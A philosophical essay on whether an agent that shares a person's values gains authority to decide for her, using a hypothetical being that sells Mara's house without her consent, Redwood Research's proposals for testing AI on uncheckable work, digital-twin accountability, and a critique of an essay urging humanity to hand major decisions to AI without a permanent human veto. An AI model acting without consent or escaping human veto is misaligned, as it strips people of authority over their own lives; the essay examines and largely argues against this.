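Mara may trust an agent because it seems to be like her, even if she has poor evidence about its values. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks and colleagues, 2019), participants learned about other people's political opinions and their skill at sorting geometric shapes. They then chose whom to consult on a shape-sorting task that paid them for correct answers. Participants tended to consult people who shared their politics, even when they had seen evidence that those people were worse at the task. They wrongly believed that like-minded people were better at sorting shapes, and were more influenced by advice from them. The experiment suggests that people can mistake political agreement for skill at something unrelated.

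Something similar may happen with artificial agents. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) had 89 people work with five artificial agents in an imagined hostage rescue. The researchers had designed the agents to match each participant's values to different degrees. Participants reported more trust in the agents whose values they rated as more similar to their own. This supports a link between perceived similarity and trust, but both measures were participants' opinions, and the experiment didn't test whether the trusted agents gave better advice.

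If people trust those who seem to share their values, anyone who wants their trust has a reason to appear to share them. The builder who wants only the contract can talk about the health of the valley as warmly as the friend does. If an adviser would say "I want what you want" no matter what he actually wanted, Mara learns nothing from hearing it. The same problem made the engineer's advice about the floor vague.

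### Testing an agent on work nobody can check

Mara could get better evidence by thinking of other values that would explain the being's behaviour and looking for decisions on which those values would lead it to disagree with her, rather than collecting more cases of agreement. She could also ask for its estimates of the facts separately from its recommendations, so that a difference in beliefs doesn't hide a difference in values. She could look at decisions it made when it had no reason to please her, to avoid being misled by what it says to win her trust.

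This works only if Mara can recognise a good decision. If she asks the being to plan the valley's next fifty years, she may be unable to judge the plan. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses this problem for AI systems that would take over nearly all the work of making their successors safe, along with major strategic decisions. People couldn't reliably check such work, even afterwards. The essay mostly sets aside the danger that a system might behave well in tests while secretly planning to seize power. It assumes developers have dealt with this danger separately, because otherwise a good test result could mean very little.

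One of its proposals is to test a system on similar work that people *can* check. For example, researchers could train a system without a field's later findings and see whether it makes sensible progress on its own, or they could test it on unpublished research. Mara could similarly give the being another valley's records up to 1970, ask what the people there should have built, and compare its plan with what happened next, provided that the being didn't already know. In other tests, researchers would give the system an easy chance to cheat and see whether it did.

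Another proposal is to measure what happens when the checking gets worse. Developers could train a system using only quick checks and then examine its work much more carefully. If it had learned to satisfy the quick checks rather than to do the job well, the careful examination should show this. They could repeat the comparison with harder tasks and better checks to try to estimate how the system would behave on tasks that even their best checks can't assess. Redwood Research doesn't expect the results to form a neat curve and thinks developers would have to rely partly on judgment.

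If developers keep adjusting a system until it passes its tests, they may end up with one that is good only at passing those tests. They can check for this with a different set of tests that they held back. But if every test relies on human judgment, a system may learn to reproduce people's mistakes along with their insights. And for some philosophical questions, people can't reach a reliable answer to compare with the system's, even with more time and effort.

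Redwood Research expects tests like these to provide useful evidence, but not a high level of assurance. Developers could run trials a fifth as long as the real project, so the difference in length is less of an obstacle than the difficulty of checking the work. A project that would take people years is hard to check because, in some fields, checking the work takes almost as long as doing it. Some actions, such as building a more capable AI, are also too dangerous to try as a test. So the essay also considers handing over work gradually, with people keeping the decisions that a system isn't yet fit to make. Mara could likewise let the being choose sites and opening hours for some years before she let it move the river. But she would learn little from those years about what it would do with the river unless some of the earlier choices had put old houses at risk.

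## What shared values leave out: authority, consent and deciding for oneself

Suppose the inorganic being's values match Mara's exactly, she knows this, and it judges better than she does about everything to do with the clinic. One morning she finds that it has sold her house. It signed the deed in her name, got a good price and bought a dry site. When she reads its reasons, she agrees that selling was best.

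Mara could agree that the sale was right and still complain that the being had no right to make it. She could also complain that she had no part in working out why it was right, or that she will have to answer to her neighbours for something she didn't do.

### A good decision by someone with no right to make it

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls the one who acts for someone else the "actor" and the one who owns the action the "author". An actor has authority to do something if the person with the right to do it has commissioned or licensed him. If Mara commissions a lawyer to sell her house, the sale binds her as though she had signed the deed herself, but only as far as the commission goes. If she told him to accept no less than £300,000 and he accepts £250,000, she owes the buyer nothing. If an actor only pretends to have authority,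 the agreement binds the actor alone. So if the being that shares Mara's values sells her house while only pretending to have her authority, she still owns the house, and the being has promised the buyer something it can't deliver.

None of these conditions depends on what the actor cares about or how well it judges. Without a commission, even a wise value twin can't bind Mara, though a foolish lawyer who has one can. Hobbes does allow a guardian to act for people who have lost the use of reason, with authority from whoever has the right to govern them. They become authors of the guardian's actions only if they recover and judge them reasonable. A court might have appointed the being as Mara's guardian if she had been delirious for months, but she was well and the being could have asked her.

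The being might reply that she would have said yes. Since it shares her values and knows her well, it is probably right, but predicting someone's consent isn't the same as getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a board meeting where the chairman proposes a date and nobody objects, so the members have tacitly agreed. In Lea Brilmayer's version, a window washer makes the same proposal. The members' silence then doesn't commit them to the date, however convenient it is, because he had no authority to propose one.

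Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to the being because it doesn't make authority depend on consent. Under his "normal justification thesis", the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would better comply with the reasons she already has by accepting the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, people already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a government can help them do so by setting up an efficient tax system. Its directives then replace some of the reasons they would otherwise weigh for themselves. Raz calls this the "service conception" of authority. An agent that shares Mara's values and has better judgment than she does seems well placed to provide such a service.

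But Raz adds an "independence condition", which excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alf, whose friendships would be better if government psychologists chose them for him. It might still be better for Alf to choose his own friends. Similarly, a friend might know what your mother would like for her birthday, but it may matter more that you choose the present.

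Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about such toys loses little by leaving the rule to the board. If deciding about them were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on that matter. Mara could likewise leave the height of the clinic's floor to the being without much regret. The decision whether to give up her home for other people's health is more like Alf's choice of friends.

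It can be hard to tell which matters a person should decide for herself. Placani argues that the value of acting on the right reasons and the value of deciding for oneself may be incommensurable, meaning there may be no way to measure one against the other. Mara might be certain that the being would choose better, and certain that it matters that she makes the choice, but still be unable to say which is more important. If so, she can't tell whether the being has authority over the sale, even though she knows everything about its values and judgment.

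Some critics think that even Raz's full theory makes authority too easy to get. Stephen Darwall describes a client who would do better by following all her financial adviser's instructions. If she ignores them, she may lose money, but she hasn't wronged the adviser, who has no standing to demand that she obey. Raz replies that the power to give someone a duty is separate from a right to her obedience, and that his thesis concerns only the power. He could also say that the client may choose not to pursue the money, or that her investments are her own decision.

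In a more troubling example from Thomas Christiano, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would be worse at it than anyone else they might appoint. By following their orders he slows down weapons production, so he complies better with his own reasons than he would by refusing. The normal justification thesis then implies that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams proposes a further requirement that an authority be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with giving orders. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) rejects one version of the wider charge that Raz's account justifies too much, on the grounds that Raz does limit an authority's jurisdiction.

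The being is trustworthy and George's employers are not, so Adams's requirement wouldn't count against the being. But it has no connection to Mara that would make her affairs its business. As Raz notes in *The Problem of Authority*, his more moderate critics most often object that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, which might come from consent or community membership.

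A. John Simmons, who thinks that only consent can give one person authority over another, imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory and then governs it justly. He thinks its rule is still unjustified. One possible reply is that we are really reacting to the violence and injustice of actual annexations. That reply doesn't work as well for Mara's house, because she still seems to have a complaint even though the being used no violence and the result was good.

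Anna Stilz gives shared values a larger role. She thinks that political institutions must reflect the judgments and priorities of the people who live under them, because otherwise those people find it hard to see themselves as running their own lives. She also thinks that people must affirm their part in a political community and accept its procedures for making decisions. If we extend her view to Mara, the being's perfect match with her priorities counts in its favour, but Mara must also accept an arrangement in which it decides.

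Other philosophers think that an urgent enough goal, such as rescuing people from violence and disorder, can justify rule without anyone's consent. If an epidemic had broken out in the valley overnight, the being might have had that defence. Without such an emergency, the clinic could have waited until Mara woke up.

### Doing the right thing without knowing why

The being could avoid taking the decision from Mara by telling her that she ought to sell and leaving her to sign the deed. If she signs because it told her to, without asking for its reasons, it hasn't usurped her authority, but she has let it do her moral thinking.

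Robert Paul Wolff thought it is always wrong to obey a command regardless of its merits, even for someone who consented to obey, because everyone has a duty to act on her own assessment of right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies that a follower of Raz could make. One is that a person uses her own judgment when she decides, on good evidence, that she will act better by following someone else's directions. The other is that there is no such duty, since acting rightly may be more important than having worked out what is right.

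Alison Hills made a narrower objection in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She describes a woman who has always enjoyed meat but comes to believe, on a trustworthy friend's word, that eating it is wrong. Hills allows that the woman may *know* this. But the woman doesn't understand why it is wrong, so she can't explain it in her own words or work out what to think about similar cases. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, if Mara sells only because the being recommended it, and not because of what the clinic would do for sick people, she does the right thing but deserves less credit for it.

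Defenders of moral testimony think this puts too much weight on the person who acts. Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that decent people often ask for moral advice, for example when they suspect their own interests are distorting their judgment. Mara has good reason to suspect this, because she loves her house. David Enoch argued in 2014 that if you know someone whose moral judgment is more reliable than yours, relying on your own exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. It would be odd to tell the people you wronged that you wanted to understand the issue for yourself.

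Enoch's argument is strongest when other people would suffer from a bad decision. If Mara had to decide which patients the clinic should treat first, the patients could reasonably prefer her to follow the better judge. The argument is weaker when she is deciding how much of her own comfort to give up. The two sides also disagree less when there is time to talk, because Mara can use the being's advice to improve her own understanding instead of just accepting its verdict.

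Because the being shares Mara's values, its reasons for selling all concern things she already cares about, and it doesn't need to persuade her to care about anything new. A hydrologist with different values might have to explain why she should care about the river's fish. The difficulty comes from the difference in ability. If the being's reasoning were so long that Mara could never follow it, she would have to take its conclusion on trust, even if they agreed about everything that matters.

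*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative, exploratory note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that AI systems act as advisers and not as decision-makers. They would ask questions, point out options the user has missed, and disagree openly when they think the user is wrong, which might leave the user with more understanding. If the user still wanted to go ahead, the AI would generally help, because the decision belongs to the user.

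In one example, the head of an AI company asks an AI system whether to pause development after worrying test results. Forethought recommends that the system reply without giving a verdict. It would suggest a 90-day pause as an alternative to stopping or carrying on, warn him that he may be overrating his company's safety culture, and ask whether he should be deciding alone. An adviser like this would have woken Mara and asked what she most feared losing with the house.

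### Who answers for what a proxy does

When Mara's friend acts for her, people in the valley may want someone to explain the result. Political theorists have studied this with elected representatives. Jane Mansbridge, in *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009), contrasts two ways for voters to get what they want. Under a sanctions model, they watch their representative closely and threaten to remove her if she disobeys. Under a selection model, they choose someone who already shares their aims and would pursue them without that threat, so they leave her fairly free to act.

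The selection model is the best political case for delegating to an agent who shares your values. Voters pick a representative who already shares their aims, so she acts from conviction rather than fear and needs much less supervision. But voters still choose her, and they can choose somebody else next time. Mansbridge also still expects her to account for what she does, mainly by explaining her reasons and discussing them with the people she represents.

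Hobbes's account settles some questions of responsibility. If Mara commissions her friend to buy a site, Mara must honour the purchase. Hobbes even thinks that if the author orders something immoral and the actor had already promised to obey, only the author has done wrong. Few people would now excuse the actor so completely. His account also works only if everyone knows who is acting for whom and what the commission allows.

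Software that acts for a particular person can make this hard to know. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) imagine a designer who builds an AI version of herself from her emails, meeting transcripts and past decisions. It answers clients, schedules her work and eventually goes to minor meetings in her place. It also commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have made bluntly. Bonagiri and colleagues identify four gaps that such a proxy can create. Which of them would close if the twin's values were exactly the designer's?

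| Gap | What goes wrong | Would a perfect match in values close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | People can't tell whether a message came from her, the twin, or someone using it | No |
| Authorization | The twin stays within a broad permission but does something she wouldn't have endorsed | Largely, if it also knows and judges as much as she does |
| Interpretation | People take the twin's tone or decision to be hers | No, though they would be less likely to get her values wrong |
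| Liability | The provider, the organisation using the twin and the designer each blame the others | No |

The designer might take the blame for a promise she never made and couldn't have prevented. Bonagiri and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure. They also point out that agreeing to let a company process your data doesn't mean agreeing to let it build a model of your mind, much less let that model speak for you. They therefore want separate permissions for each use, labels on anything a twin produces, records of what it did, and a way to switch it off.

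Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) go further in *From Role to Person*, holding that a "twin agent", which would represent an absent employee to her colleagues, should never impersonate her or commit her to anything. Suppose Mara's twin tells the builder that she doesn't mind a tin roof, and he is surprised. The twin may have a poor model of Mara, the builder may not know her as well as he thought, or the software may have made something up. He can't tell which from the message. Andersson and Elmqvist identified this problem by thinking through a design, not by experiment. They suggest that a twin cite something the person wrote, so that a colleague can check the claim.

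The builder would have this problem even if the twin were perfect, because he has no way to know that it is. But clear labels, records and contracts could solve much of it. If Mara had announced in writing that the being could buy a site on her behalf for up to a certain price, the builder would know whom to ask or sue. This complaint is therefore about careless arrangements rather than delegation itself, unlike the complaint that the being had no right to sell the house.

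### Would an agent with Mara's values hand the decision back?

Someone might object that a perfect value twin would never have sold the house. Mara values deciding such things for herself, so a being with all her values would have that value too and would have left the decision to her. On this view, the sale shows only that the being's values didn't perfectly match hers.

This reply depends on how we describe Mara's values. So far we have given utilities to outcomes such as "Mara sells the house and the clinic stays open", which leave out who made the choice. An agent could match all those utilities and have no reason to wait for her to decide. If we add her wish to decide for herself, it may be a value that refers to its holder, like Otto's wish to live.

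| How we describe the wish | What the being wants | Does it hand the decision back? |
|---|---|---|
| We leave it out | The best outcome, whoever chooses it | No |
| "That I decide" | To decide for itself | No |
| "That Mara decides" | Mara to decide | Yes, if the wish has enough weight |
| "That people decide about their own lives" | Mara to decide about her house | Yes, if the wish has enough weight and nobody else's choices outweigh hers |

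So the reply works only if we count the wish among the shared values and read it as concern for *Mara's* choosing.

How much Mara values choosing for herself also matters. In the earlier example, if the clinic has an even chance of surviving, she will keep her house, which is worth 6 to her. Someone who knew whether the clinic would survive could get her 8 on average. Suppose that choosing for herself is worth a further w. If the being tells her what it knows and she believes it, she can choose for herself and get 8 + w, so the being should hand the decision back however small w is. But if she couldn't follow what it told her, or wouldn't believe it, she would get only 6 + w by choosing for herself, and the being would keep the decision unless w were more than 2.

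Someone who thinks Mara has a *right* to decide about her house won't be satisfied with this. Philosophers often treat rights as side constraints, which limit what others may do to someone even when breaking them would produce more good. A being that merely valued her choosing might override her decision and take the deed today to stop her from doing something that would leave her with fewer choices later. For Mara to be secure, the being must treat her refusal as settling the matter, not as one more consideration to weigh.

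Suppose Mara also believes in such rights, and the being therefore respects them. Its values would then lead it to leave the house alone, because they imply that it needs her permission to sell. Having her values therefore can't be a substitute for asking her. If Mara does give permission, most of the problem disappears. She can authorize the being to sell, set a lowest price and keep the power to change her mind until it signs.

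### The proposal to hand over major decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026) raises the same questions on a much larger scale. In this essay, Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer who was visiting Forethought at the time, argues that humanity should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. The writer expects future systems to be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with rapid technological change.

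These systems wouldn't be value twins. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want them to preserve people's current values, because every past society made serious moral errors and ours probably has as well. The systems would reflect on moral questions and change their values when they found good reasons to. If there are moral truths, the systems would follow them. If not, they would look for a compromise between the values people would hold after careful reflection.

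The handover would come only after strong evidence that the systems weren't secretly scheming. They would also need stable preferences, skill at philosophy and a willingness to keep revising their values, and they would have to do well at lesser tasks first, such as running a company. The essay allows for a period in which people decide with the systems' advice. But it rejects a permanent human veto, arguing that letting a novice veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves wouldn't improve his play.

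Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers to the charge that this would disenfranchise people. If the charge is correct, AI systems that reason well about morality will recognise this and leave people more freedom. Most beings in the future may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could disenfranchise far more beings than it protects. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions, and we already elect representatives and don't let children vote. Even if participation matters in itself, Bentham's Bulldog thinks the interests of billions of digital minds for each disenfranchised human would outweigh it.

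The first of these answers is the hand-back reply again and has the same weakness. People would keep their freedom only if the systems judged it important enough, and nobody could overrule a judgment that it wasn't. The comparison with representatives is also incomplete, because voters choose their representatives and can replace them. Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handover reversible by some legal process, which would preserve some of that control. But the essay also argues for a handover partly because people would reject the systems' advice, for example about the suffering of wild animals, so the systems would need authority for the very acts that people are least likely to authorize.

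The chess comparison assumes that only the quality of the move matters. That is true in chess, where nobody would think a loss was better because an amateur had chosen it, but it is disputed in politics. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* argues that any legitimate authority democracies have comes partly from the morality of their procedures, and that Raz's account can't accommodate this. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also concludes that Raz's normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If these papers are correct, AI systems wouldn't gain the right to make political decisions just by making better ones.

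Perhaps the most serious problem is that the essay combines two different arguments. The first is that AI systems should decide because they are wise, and the second is that digital minds should have political rights because their lives can go well or badly. If the second argument is sound, digital minds should have a vote whether or not they are wise, and outvoting us wouldn't be usurpation. But they would then be fellow citizens rather than guardians. The wisest systems also might not be conscious at all, and a system that felt nothing would have no interests of its own to protect. Its claim to rule would have to rest on its wisdom, like that of the being that sold Mara's house.

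The possibility of enormous numbers of digital minds is still a serious challenge. If handing over power were the only way to prevent suffering on a vast scale, many people who believe in a right to self-government would think it should give way. But the argument also requires that people would neglect digital minds, that AI systems wouldn't, and that nothing short of a handover, such as legal protection or a vote for digital minds, would protect them nearly as well. Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons for the first two claims, but relies heavily on guesses about how people and AI systems will behave.

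The proposal to leave the solar system to humans is easier to defend than a complete handover. It resembles Raz's independence condition, because it leaves people the decisions that most affect their own lives and gives AI systems the ones that few people now think about. People would still have to agree to the division and keep a way to enforce it against systems far more capable than they are.
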